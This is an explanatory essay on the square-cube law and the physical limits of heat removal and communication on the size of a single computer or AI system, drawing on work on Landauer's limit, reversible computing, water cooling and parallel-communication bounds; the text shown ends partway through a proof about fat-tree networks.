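# The square-cube law and the physical limits on the size of a single computing system

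## Volume, surface and the size of a computer

The square-cube law is the geometric rule that when a solid grows without changing its proportions, its surface area grows as the square of its length and its volume as the cube. A large body therefore has less surface for each unit of volume than a small one of the same shape. This helps to explain why an elephant has a harder time keeping cool than a mouse, and why engineers cannot enlarge an aeroplane simply by multiplying every measurement. The rule also matters for computers, because a computer does its work throughout its volume, while its waste heat and data have to pass through its surface. This raises the question of whether engineers can make one computer, or one AI system, as large as they like.

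Galileo set out the law in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which the speakers discuss a claim by an old workman at the Venetian shipyard. The workman says that a big ship needs heavier supports at its launch than a small boat, or it will break under its own weight, and one speaker does not see how geometry could allow this. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, answers that every machine has "a necessary limit beyond which neither art nor nature can pass" if the larger machine has the same material and proportions as the smaller. The physicist Michael Fowler reprints the exchange in *Galileo on Scaling*. Salviati adds that nature could produce a giant ten times a man's height only by a miracle or by greatly thickening his bones. Computer builders can change both proportions and materials, and much of the dispute over how large a computer can grow is about how far such changes can raise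 the limit.

A thousand separate computers, each a cube one unit wide, have 6,000 exposed faces in total. Stacked into a block 10 cubes on a side, they have 600, a tenth as many. If each computer still produces as much heat as it did alone, each exposed face must pass ten times as much heat. A block 100 cubes on a side holds a million computers and has a hundredth of the surface they would have separately.

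### What a large AI computer consists of

An AI chip, or GPU, is a thin piece of silicon that does many simple calculations at once. The usual unit for counting them is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Rubin GPU from NVIDIA, the leading maker of such chips, performs up to 35 million billion FLOPs per second in a low-precision format for training, and has 288 gigabytes of memory beside it.

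A rack is a cabinet that holds many chips with their power supplies, cables and cooling. NVIDIA's current rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs. The previous generation's rack, also with 72 GPUs, is a little over 2 metres tall, has a base of about half a square metre and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Racks for other purposes commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Very fast links join the chips inside each of these NVIDIA racks into a scale-up domain. A slower network joins many racks into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses clusters with their power and cooling equipment. One of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometres.

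One of the two kinds of job is training an AI model. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which determine what output it gives for each input, and training means finding good values for them. The chips process a batch of examples, work out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, combine their results, update the parameters and start on the next batch. Because each chip handles only part of the batch or holds only part of the model, the chips normally have to exchange data for every batch. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years.

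Running a model means using its trained parameters to answer requests. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips read the parameters again for each token.

In both jobs, two properties of a link decide how long the chips wait for data. Bandwidth is how much data can pass a point per second. Latency is the delay before the first piece of a message arrives, however small the message. Ian Foster's 1995 textbook on parallel programming, which Argonne National Laboratory hosts, treats the cost of a message as a fixed start-up cost plus a cost proportional to its length:

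$$\text{time} = \text{latency} + \frac{\text{amount of data}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

Adding cables raises bandwidth but does not reduce latency. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so every kilometre adds about 5 microseconds.

### Flat and solid hardware

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which memory bandwidth almost entirely determines speed. When 20 NVIDIA H100 chips run a model of 1.6 trillion parameters for one user, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but moving the parameters from memory to the processors takes about 27 milliseconds. The job therefore uses 0.2% of the chips' peak speed. Serving 100 users at once lets the chips use each parameter 100 times per reading, which raises that share to about 20% before other overheads.

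One commenter replied that the gap is "a simple consequence of scaling geometry". Computing power grows with a device's area if the device is flat, or with its volume if it is solid like a brain, while interconnect "scales with dimension minus one". A system of length $L$ that fills $d$ dimensions has computing power proportional to $L^d$ and a boundary proportional to $L^{d-1}$. The square-cube law is the case $d = 3$.

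The square-cube law only partly explains the 1,000-to-1 gap between arithmetic and memory on an H100. It gives how fast a gap widens when a device grows and nothing else changes, but not how wide the gap is, which depends on the wiring and memory that designers chose. The Rubin chip does about 900 8-bit operations for each byte it can read, on NVIDIA's figures, compared with roughly 1,000 for the H100 on the post's figures. Arithmetic speed rose about sixfold between the two chips, and the designers increased memory bandwidth to match.

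The value of $d$ matters a good deal, though, and it changes from one part of a data centre to another. A million unit cubes can lie in a flat sheet or stand in a solid block:

| Arrangement of a million cubes | Exposed faces | Faces on a cut through the middle | Longest distance, corner to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet, 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 | 2,004,000 | 1,000 | 1,414 |
| Block, 100 × 100 × 100 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 173 |

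The sheet has 33 times as much surface for shedding heat as the block, but the block has ten times as much room for cables between its two halves, and its far corners are an eighth as far apart. With a thousand times as many cubes, the cross-section available for those cables grows about 32-fold in the sheet and 100-fold in the block. A flat layout therefore makes cooling easier and communication harder than a solid one does, which is a good reason to treat the two problems separately.

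The working parts of a chip lie in a thin, flat layer, so doubling the chip's width quadruples both its computing power and the area of the face through which heat can leave, but only doubles the length of the edge, where designers place the memory. The memory consists of stacked chips, so heat from the inner layers has to pass through the outer ones. Racks also produce heat throughout their volume. A rack with the dimensions Epoch AI gives has about 6 square metres of outer surface to release 100 kilowatts of heat, about 16 times the power of full midday sunlight on the same area. Operators therefore pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips and carry the heat out in pipes.

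At scales larger than the height of a building, hardware again spreads outward rather than upward. A company that wants twice the computing power puts up another building on more land, with its own outdoor cooling machinery, so the heat per acre need not rise, but the distances between machines do. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a two-storey building in Wisconsin, designed in response to this problem, where racks connect to those above and below as well as those alongside. Putting the same racks on two floors shortens each side of the floor by about 30%. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), about a sister site in Atlanta, calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" and gives shorter cables as the reason for the second storey. Microsoft publishes no measurement of what the second storey gained, so this is evidence of little more than that the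 designers took distance seriously.

### Three separate claims

Warnings that a computer or an AI cannot grow without limit tend to combine separate claims about heat, communication and single AI systems. The technical literature usually keeps at least heat and communication apart. Anders Sandberg, in a paper on planet-sized minds, lists communication delay separately from the density and speed of the processing elements. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) separates limits on energy and time from limits on space and time, and finds that the space and time limits appear tighter and capture interconnect bottlenecks.

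According to the heat claim, a computer makes heat in proportion to its volume and loses it through its surface, so beyond some size it has to run slower or spread out. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) uses thermodynamics to derive a bound for ordinary computing in which the maximum rate grows as the two-thirds power of volume. This bound sets no largest size, because a machine with 1,000 times the volume could still do 100 times the work, though with less work per litre. *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011) assumes that forced air or water can remove a fixed amount of heat from every unit of volume, up to 100 million watts per cubic metre, so its calculation does not depend on the outer surface. Today's racks produce about a thousandth of that heat per cubic metre. The assumption can hold only while there is room for the coolant's pipes, which also have to cross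 the surface. Measurements of working data centres can show how close operators are to running out of that room.

The communication claim is that the traffic inside a computer outgrows the links that carry it, so added chips spend more and more of their time waiting. Geometry limits only the capacity of the links. The traffic depends on the algorithm, and for some algorithms it grows more slowly than the computation. Foster's textbook gives the example of a grid of 64 points in which each point's next value depends on its four neighbours. If 64 processors hold one point each, they pass 256 values at every step. If four processors hold a block of 16 points each, they do the same arithmetic but pass only the values along the edges of the blocks, 64 in all. Here the square-cube law works in favour of large blocks, because both the traffic and the links grow with the surface.

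Other algorithms repeatedly combine data from the whole machine. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) models supercomputers as computing power spread evenly over their floor area. It concludes that the speed of light would soon limit even machines orders of magnitude denser than today's when they run two such algorithms, the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations, and the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The paper notes that distance measured along the network would match real machines better than distance across the floor. Neither algorithm is neural network training, so testing the claim for AI requires a mathematical account of what training demands, measurements of real bandwidth at each distance, and models that combine the two. The account of training should include its emulation slowdown, the factor by which an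 algorithm runs slower on distributed hardware than on an ideal machine where all data is equally close.

The fragmentation claim is that a single AI therefore cannot grow past a certain size and has to break up into many. It depends on the communication claim and on a further premise about how much delay a mind can have and still be one mind. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, also by Sandberg, compares the time a signal takes to cross the system with the time one step of local processing takes. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses much the same ratio to measure how parallel a computer has to be. In the human brain, delays run from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio reaches about 10, yet the brain still works as one mind.

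In a data centre, the ratio of signal delay to step time depends on what counts as a step. A signal takes 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of fibre. That is 10,000 ticks of a chip running at two billion ticks a second, but a negligible part of a one-second training round.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* uses human history as an analogy for the far end of the scale. When messages took months to cross a continent, more than a billion times the roughly one-millisecond tick of human thought, cultures split into sub-cultures and languages into dialects. But human tribes could not copy one another's memories, as two copies of an AI model might.

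Attempts to train one model at several sites bear on the fragmentation claim more directly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Even if such a run succeeded, it would not fully settle the question, because a company can train one model and then run it as thousands of separate copies. Whether those copies make up one AI or many depends on how much they have to share while they work.

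## Physical bounds on removing heat

Computing must produce heat, and that heat must leave through the computer's outer surface. How far this limits the size of a real machine depends on how much heat each operation produces and on what carries the heat away.

### The least heat a computation can make

An AND gate, one of the basic circuits of a chip, takes in two bits (each a 0 or a 1) and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four possible inputs give a 0, so the input can't be worked out from a 0 alone, and the chip has lost information. As far as physicists know, however, two different physical states never turn into the same state. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, explain that when a computer erases a bit, the bit moves out of its memory and into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, and this extra random motion is heat.

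The minimum amount of heat comes from counting states. The surroundings need twice as many possible states as before, one set for each value the lost bit might have had. Doubling the number of states open to a large body at temperature $T$ takes an energy of

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $\ln 2$ is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules for each erased bit. Rolf Landauer published the principle in 1961, and physicists confirmed it by experiment in 2012. Refrigerating the computer does not lower the total, because $T$ is the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up. A computer that released its heat straight into deep space, at 3 K, could in principle erase bits for a hundredth of the energy.

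Present chips run far above this minimum. An NVIDIA H100 does about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, which is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. This somewhat overstates the gap, since one multiplication erases many bits. If every one of the chip's 80 billion transistors erased a bit on each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, the minimum heat would be 0.42 watts, about 1,700 times less than the chip produces. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) makes the same generous assumption for an older processor with 4.3 billion transistors and also finds a gap of three orders of magnitude.

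*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips, uses more than the minimum energy per switch. Thermal motion would randomly flip a bit held in place by only the minimum energy, so a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times as much. Present gates use between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-13}$ joules per switch, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum, and turn almost all of it into heat.

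Wires often use more energy than gates. A signal has to charge the whole length of wire it travels along, and the capacitance per centimetre of on-chip wire has hardly changed since 2007. According to estimates collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5. The heat per operation therefore rises if a larger machine has to move its data farther.

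Their central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, with a standard deviation of roughly a factor of five. The efficiency of AI chips has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace the improvement would take about 20 years. Computing that now produces 700 watts of heat would then produce about 3.4 watts.

### From volume to surface

Suppose that each operation produces at least $e$ joules of heat, and that each square metre of surface can pass at most $\phi$ watts. A computer with surface area $A$ can then keep up at most

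$$R = \frac{\phi A}{e}$$

operations per second. If the computer grows equally in all directions, its surface grows as $V^{2/3}$, where $V$ is its volume, and so does $R$. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would raise $R$ by 200 at every size and leave the exponent as it was.

The rate at which a machine can lose heat is limited by the smallest convex surface that encloses it, the shape that cling film would take around it. Fins and folds add area, but their heat still has to pass through that surface. *Engines of Parsimony*, by the Cambridge mathematician Hannah Earley, assumes in one example that a surface can radiate 500 watts per square metre. At that rate, a ball with a radius of 1 metre can shed 6.3 kilowatts, enough for about nine H100s. A ball ten times as wide has room for far more chips but can cool only about 900. Earley concludes that in a large computer of the ordinary kind, only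 an outer shell can compute, while the interior has to stay empty or do something that makes almost no heat, such as storing data.

### Reversible computing

The derivation treats $e$ as fixed. However, Landauer's minimum applies only to erased bits, so a computer that erased none could in principle get below it. Such a computer is reversible, meaning that after every step it still holds enough information to run the step backwards. Ordinary addition is not reversible, since a 6 could have come from 2 and 4 or from 1 and 5, but a circuit that outputs the first number along with the sum is. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a reversible machine can do any computation an ordinary one can. In *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, an interview published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, the computer scientist Michael Frank says the hardware must also carry out each step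 by a physical process that produces almost no entropy, a measure of lost information.

Reversible hardware still makes some heat, and makes more the faster it runs. Frank and Knight write the entropy that a device produces per operation as $b/t$, where $t$ is the time the operation takes and $b$ is a constant for the type of device. A device that runs at half the speed makes half as much heat per operation. Earley's bound follows in a few steps:

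1. Fill the volume with $N$ devices, so that $N$ grows as $V$.
2. If each does $s$ operations per second, the whole machine does $R = Ns$.
3. Each operation makes heat in proportion to $s$, so the total heat grows as $Ns^2$, which equals $R^2/N$.
4. The total heat cannot exceed what the surface can pass, which grows as $A$.
5. So $R^2$ can grow at most as $AN$, and $R$ at most as $\sqrt{AV}$.

Since $A$ grows as $V^{2/3}$, this is the same as $V^{5/6}$. A reversible machine with 1,000 times the volume could do 316 times the work, compared with 100 times for an ordinary one. Each device in the larger reversible machine would run at about a third of the speed it would have in the smaller machine.

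Frank (1999) had already reached this scaling in *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, which states it as an advantage of order $D^{1/2}$ over an ordinary machine of the same diameter $D$. Earley added an argument that no computer can exceed it. *Engines of Parsimony* derives the same $\sqrt{AV}$ bound separately for quantum machines, mechanical machines, and computers made of drifting molecules whose reactions run backwards nearly as often as forwards.

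At extreme sizes other physics takes over, and the paper sets out four regimes for a reversible machine:

| Size of the machine | Fastest growth of computing rate | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Typically under a nanometre | $V$ | The quantum limit on how often matter of a given energy can change state; heat escapes easily |
| Up to a radius of about 400 million km | $V^{5/6}$ | Heat leaving through the surface |
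| Larger than that | $V^{1/2}$ | Heat, and the need to avoid gravitational collapse |
| About the size of the visible universe | $V^{1/3}$ | The quantum limit again, and gravitational collapse |

The boundary at 400 million kilometres assumes a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the same as water. A solid ball of that density and radius, which would reach from the Sun to the asteroid belt, would collapse into a black hole. A larger machine has to be a hollow shell, and its mass can grow only in proportion to its radius. With mass in place of volume in the formula, the rate grows as the square root of the product of area and radius, or as $V^{1/2}$.

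The area of the shell grows faster than its mass, so each device can shed more heat and run faster as the shell expands. Eventually every device runs at its quantum maximum. After that, the computer's total rate can grow only in proportion to its mass, which is proportional to the radius, or $V^{1/3}$. An ordinary machine, whose rate has grown in proportion to its surface area throughout, catches up with the reversible one at this point. The shell's gravity would also slow the computer, as seen by a distant user, by up to a factor of three.

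Only the $V^{5/6}$ regime is relevant to machines that people might build, and even there the bound is too optimistic about reversible hardware because it assumes that each device works alone. Earley (2021), in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, finds that interactions between molecular devices undermine the $V^{5/6}$ result, although these devices can still scale better than ordinary machines. Random damage inside the machine, from radioactive decay for example, grows with volume, and the heat from repairing it brings back the $V^{2/3}$ law at large enough sizes.

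Software is another difficulty. Frank and Knight calculate that with a memory-saving version of Bennett's method, a job that takes one minute on an ordinary processor of their day would take about a year. Programmers can avoid most of this slowdown for some tasks, such as simulating reversible physical systems, by writing reversible programs. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, by the computer scientist Igor Markov, adds that conventional chips would gain little from reversible computing, because 30 to 60% of their energy goes into wires and the circuits that boost signals along them. The chips that now train AI models are irreversible, so the $V^{2/3}$ bound applies to them.

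Reversibility also matters less if a machine can spread out. Frank and Knight consider a simulation of $N \times N \times N$ cells in which each cell depends on its neighbours, as in a weather model. If the computer's width can grow no faster than $N$, the time per step grows as $N$ for an ordinary machine and as $N^{1/2}$ for a reversible one. If the processors can be any distance apart, which lets heat escape but makes messages travel farther, the times grow only as $N^{1/3}$ and $N^{1/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, the reversible machine's advantage at $N = 1{,}000$ is 32-fold when both machines are compact and less than twofold when both can spread out. A company with land to build on therefore has much less reason to choose reversible hardware for its scaling alone.

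### Carrying the heat out in pipes

All of these bounds treat $\phi$, the heat that a square metre of surface can pass, as a constant, but engineers can change it greatly. Frank and Knight's version of the surface bound shows how, because its maximum flux is the entropy per cubic metre of outgoing material multiplied by the material's speed. If pipes bring cold water to every chip and take warm water away, the heat never has to pass through layers of hot machinery, and the limit becomes the flow of coolant through the outer surface.

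The economist Robin Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, applied this to whole cities full of computers. He expected the energy per gate operation to reach Landauer's minimum around 2035, after which only reversible hardware could go on improving, and he asked how fast an owner should run such hardware. If $N$ processors run at speed $s$, the hardware costs $pN$. Energy and cooling cost $qNs^2$, because heat per operation rises with speed. The cost per unit of work is then

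$$\frac{pN + qNs^2}{Ns} = \frac{p}{s} + qs$$

which is lowest when $p = qs^2$, so that the owner spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Hanson thought that pipes, and the space to hold them, would be the main expense of cooling, and concluded that they would take up roughly half the volume of such a city.

That estimate is loose. Some of the budget goes to generating power, so half of the budget is not half of the space. The date also looks early. Even the most efficient gates that Ho and colleagues list use 35,000 times the minimum energy, and if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, closing that gap would take about 40 years. But Hanson's main argument, about whether cooling limits the size of a city, does not depend on either figure.

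Hanson proposes solving the square-cube problem with pipes that branch, as blood vessels do, from a few wide ones at the city's edge to many narrow ones that reach every machine. Each time the city doubles in volume, it needs one more set of wider pipes, which takes up the same fraction of the space as the previous set. The pipes' share of the city's volume therefore grows only as the logarithm of that volume. Hanson claims that the drop in pressure along the pipes also grows logarithmically. Economists often model a city's output as growing faster than its size, so larger cities could easily pay for the extra plumbing if they have plenty of cool air or water nearby.

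A reader of the post objected that cities grow outward, not upward. This is correct, but Hanson's problem remains if the coolant enters from the sides. A flat city's volume grows as the square of its width, while the side area available for pipes grows only in proportion to the width. The volume to cool per unit of entry area therefore grows in proportion to the width, just as it does in a city that also grows upward. The problem disappears only if the coolant enters from above or below. A flat city can then grow to any width, because the entry area grows in proportion to the volume.

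Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, designed a branching cooling system of this kind. Frank's slide *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists it at 10 kilowatts per square centimetre with a temperature of 273 K, the freezing point of water. An H100 produces about 86 watts per square centimetre of silicon. At the listed rate, 10 square metres of Drexler's system could remove a gigawatt. Nobody has built it, so the figure is an estimate of what physics may allow, not of what a contractor could install.

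Ordinary pipes need somewhat more room than that. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 megajoules as it warms by 10 K, so carrying away a gigawatt, the heat output of about 1.4 million H100s, takes 24 cubic metres of water per second. At a modest 1 metre per second, that flow needs 24 square metres of pipe cross-section, or one pipe 5.5 metres across, plus a second pipe of the same size for the return.

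NVIDIA's 100-kilowatt racks produce roughly 100 kilowatts of heat per cubic metre. Packed together with no aisles, enough of them to produce a gigawatt would fill a cube 21.5 metres on a side. The two cooling pipes would take up less than 2% of the cube's surface, so the square-cube law does not prevent heat removal at this size.

If the cube grows, the water has to move faster in proportion to its side $L$. Suppose that pipes may take up a tenth of the surface, half of that for water coming in and half for water going out. The speed of the water is then

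$$u = \frac{qL^3}{0.05 \times 6L^2 \times C} = \frac{qL}{0.3\,C}$$

where $q$ is the heat per cubic metre of machine, 100 kilowatts, and $C$ is the heat that each cubic metre of water carries, 42 megajoules.

Pumping power grows faster than this. In wide pipes at these speeds the flow is turbulent, and the pressure the pumps must supply rises roughly as the square of the speed. Pumping power is pressure times flow, so it grows as $L^5$, while the computer's own power grows as $L^3$. The table assumes that the water loses ten times its kinetic energy to friction, bends and junctions. It leaves out the narrow channels at each chip, where the pressure need not change with the machine's size.

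| Side of the cube | Heat produced | Speed of the water | Pumping power, as a share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 m | 1 gigawatt | 0.17 m/s | under 0.001% |
| 100 m | 100 gigawatts | 0.8 m/s | 0.008% |
| 1 km | 100 terawatts | 8 m/s | 0.8% |
| 10 km | 100,000 terawatts | 80 m/s | 75% |

These figures count against part of Hanson's argument. He claims that pressure rises only as the logarithm of the city's width, in both smooth and turbulent flow. This works when the flow is slow and smooth, because widening a pipe then reduces friction enough to make up for the higher speed. It seems to fail for turbulent flow, where the pressure has to rise as the square of the city's width if the pipes keep the same share of the surface.

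His conclusion still holds at any size worth considering. The 1-kilometre cube would produce about five times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources, and the 10-kilometre cube would produce nearly as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Supplies of electricity and cool water would run out long before pumping became the main difficulty.

The $V^{2/3}$ law still applies to a water-cooled machine, because once the water's top speed is fixed, the heat it can remove is proportional to the machine's surface area. Water cooling raises the size at which the law starts to matter. A cube of hardware as dense as today's racks could be no more than 3 centimetres on a side if it were cooled only through its surface at 500 watts per square metre. With water moving at 10 metres per second through a tenth of its surface, it could be about 1.3 kilometres on a side, roughly 40,000 times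 as long.

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov calls limits on energy and power derived from first principles "very loose" and says that reasonably tight limits of any kind are rare. In one of his examples, chipmakers used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation, although a basic law of optics seems to imply that such light cannot print features smaller than about 70 nanometres. They did this partly by distorting the pattern in advance to compensate for blur.

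Another of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By two calculations from basic physics, it could continue for another 150 or 600 years. By the chip industry's roadmap, which took account of technology and cost, it could continue for another 10 to 20.

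## Mathematical bounds on communication in large parallel machines

Even with perfect cooling, a computer has to move data between its parts, and no signal travels faster than light. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd gives the time that a message needs to cross a computer of radius $R$ as

$$t_{\text{com}} = \frac{2R}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Light crosses a 3-centimetre chip in 0.1 nanoseconds, a fifth of a tick if the chip runs at two billion ticks a second. It needs about 670 ticks to cross a 100-metre hall and 85 million to cross a computer as wide as the Earth.

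Shrinking the computer does not remove the delay if its parts also get faster. Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram laptop that computes as fast as quantum mechanics allows. It is only 10 centimetres wide, but each of its bits would flip about 10 billion times while a signal crossed it. Nearly all of its steps would have to run without waiting for distant results. The flip time and the crossing time would become similar only if the laptop were compressed into a black hole.

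### How distance limits a single job

Suppose that identical processors fill a space of $d$ dimensions, one to each unit of volume. In one step, a processor does one operation and passes data to its neighbours. If the answer to a job has to appear in one place after $t$ steps, a processor $r$ units away must finish its part $r$ steps early, and a processor more than $t$ units away cannot contribute at all. The number of processors within reach grows as $t^d$, and each does at most $t$ operations. The total number of operations $T$ can therefore grow no faster than $t^{d+1}$, which means that the job needs at least about

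$$t \approx T^{1/(d+1)}$$

steps. Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, proved a fuller version for a problem with $I$ inputs and $K$ outputs. Up to a constant factor, the time is at least the largest of $I^{1/d}$, $K^{1/d}$ and $T^{1/(d+1)}$. The terms for inputs and outputs appear because data take up room. If each processor holds one input, $I$ inputs fill a region about $I^{1/d}$ units wide, and something has to cross it.

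A job of $10^{24}$ operations therefore needs about $10^6$ steps in three dimensions and about $10^8$ in a plane. Allowing for the early finish of distant processors raises the first figure to about 1.3 million. The input term changes the three-dimensional figure only if the job has more than $10^{18}$ inputs. If distance did not matter, a machine with enough processors could sum $10^{24}$ numbers in 80 steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

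The bound also implies that each job has a best size of machine. Multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, takes about $n^3$ multiplications by the standard method. If $N$ processors share the work, the arithmetic takes about $n^3/N$ steps, while data need about $N^{1/3}$ steps to cross a solid machine. For $n = 10{,}000$ the figures are:

| Processors | Steps of arithmetic | Steps to cross the machine |
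|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 10,000 | 460 |
| $10^9$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10^{10}$ | 100 | 2,150 |

A billion processors is about the best choice, and the extra nine billion in the last row would make the job slower if data had to reach all of them. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (Stout, 2024) gives a method that reaches this optimum. It cuts each matrix into quarters, sends the eight resulting multiplications to the eight corners of the machine, and repeats this until the pieces are small. Then it adds the partial results on the way back. The time grows as $n^{3/4}$, which matches Fisher's bound for $n^3$ operations. In a plane, the best possible time grows as $n$, and neither extra processors nor cleverer arithmetic can improve on that.

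Stout also shows that a solid machine could reach $n^{2/3}$ with methods that need fewer than $n^3$ multiplications, but calls the constant factors "impractically large". Solid machines are still some way off because existing stacked chips have much weaker connections between layers than within them.

Markov, in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, calls Fisher's result "a reasonably tight limit" and uses it to estimate the gain from stacking chips in three dimensions. A job that takes $t$ steps on a flat machine would take about $t^{3/4}$ on a three-dimensional one, but only if engineers could keep adding layers indefinitely. Two or three layers do not change the exponent. The result also conflicts with Gustafson's law, a 1988 rule of thumb that a job can grow in proportion to the number of processors without taking longer. Once a three-dimensional machine works at Fisher's bound,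 a connected job a thousand times as large takes at least 5.6 times as long, however many processors it uses.

Present machines are nowhere near this bound on large jobs. If the processors in the $10^{24}$-operation example were 1 millimetre apart and signals moved at the speed of light, the job would take about 4 microseconds. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need nearly three hours even at peak speed. A machine that finished in 4 microseconds at the H100's energy per operation would produce more heat in that time than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. For a job of this kind, heat would limit the machine long before the speed of light did. Fisher's bound describes how the minimum time grows, but it does not give the size at which a real data centre starts to lose performance, which depends much more on how much data each operation needs from elsewhere.

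### The cost of treating all memory as equally close

The parallel random-access machine (PRAM) is an idealised computer in which every processor can reach any memory cell in one unit of time. Culler, Karp and colleagues (1996) object that this assumption ignores important bottlenecks. Anderson and Snyder analysed four algorithms and found that it makes some programming styles look optimal when no physical parallel computer can achieve the predicted performance. Programs in those styles turn out slower than programs that account for the extra time needed to reach distant memory.

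The problem is worst for a centralised algorithm, in which any step may need data held anywhere in the system. For example, a million processors might sit in a flat grid, 1,000 on a side, each with its own memory and a link to each neighbour. At every step of the ideal program, each processor requests a number from a random place in the grid.

1. On average, half of the processors request a number from the other half of the grid, so 500,000 requests and 500,000 replies have to cross the middle.
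2. A cut through the middle passes through only 1,000 links.
3. If each link carries one message in each direction per step, the crossing takes at least 500 steps.
4. The distance to a random processor averages 667 steps each way, so delay costs about as much as congestion.

The same million processors in a solid block, 100 on a side, have 10,000 links across the middle. The crossing then takes at least 50 steps, and the average distance is 100. In general, the traffic grows as $p$, the number of processors, while the bisection bandwidth (the total bandwidth across the weakest cut into equal halves) grows as $p^{(d-1)/d}$. Dividing one by the other gives the emulation slowdown:

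$$\frac{p}{p^{(d-1)/d}} = p^{1/d}$$

For $p$ processors in $d$ dimensions, the lower bound on communication time is about $p^{1/d}$ steps, up to a constant factor. This is about 1,000 steps for a million processors in a plane and about 100 in a solid. A machine need not do much worse than this, because it can deliver requests by sorting them by destination, and Stout cites a method by Thompson and Kung that sorts $p$ items on a $d$-dimensional grid in about $p^{1/d}$ steps.

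A slowdown of $p^{1/3}$ means that the useful speed of a solid machine grows as $p^{2/3}$. The square-cube law gives the same exponent for an irreversible computer limited by heat, because both heat and data have to cross a surface. However, every operation makes heat, while only some operations need distant data. If the program did 1,000 operations on local data for each distant request, the million-processor block would spend most of its time computing. Faster links would have the same effect, so the size at which a real machine slows down depends on the measured bandwidth of its links as well as on geometry.

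### Better wiring

The grid has few links across its middle, but other networks have many more. A hypercube with $p$ processors links each one to $\log_2 p$ others. With a million processors, each has 20 links, a message crosses at most 20 links, and 500,000 links cross the middle. Leiserson (1989), in *VLSI Theory and Parallel Supercomputing*, explains that a hypercube can simulate any network with the same number of processors and a fixed number of links per processor, with a slowdown by a factor of only about $\log p$.

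A hypercube's wires take up a lot of room, though. Clark Thompson proved that a flat layout in which $w$ wires cross the middle needs an area of at least about $w^2$. A hypercube of $p$ processors has $p/2$ wires across its middle, so its area grows as $p^2$. In three dimensions its volume grows as $p^{3/2}$. A million-processor hypercube would have ample bandwidth, but it would fill a billion units of volume, 1,000 times as much as the compact block, and would be 1,000 units wide instead of 100. The number of links a message crosses doesn't reflect this extra distance. Vitányi (1987) derived a lower bound on the average length of the wires from a network's symmetry and its diameter, the largest number of links between any two processors, in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*.

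Leiserson, who had been sceptical of general-purpose parallel computers because of the wiring they require, proposed comparing networks that take up equal space rather than networks with equal numbers of processors. A network is universal in this sense if it can simulate any other network of the same area or volume with a small slowdown. The hypercube is not universal, because a hypercube that fits in a given area has far fewer processors than a grid of the same area.

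The fat-tree passes. Its processors sit at the ends of the branches of a tree, with switches where the branches join, and its links get thicker towards the trunk. In the three-dimensional version, a branch with $m$ processors has about $m^{2/3}$ wires leading out of it, which is roughly the number that could pass through the surface of a block of that volume. The proof that this network is universal goes as follows:

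1. Take any network that fits in the same volume, and assign each of its processors to the fat-tree processor in the corresponding position.
2. Replace every wire of the old network with a message in the fat-tree.
3. Consider any branch of the fat-tree. It stands for a region of the old network, and the number of wires leaving that region cannot exceed what its surface had room for.
4. The fat-tree's link out of that branch has about the same capacity, so no link carries much more than it can handle.

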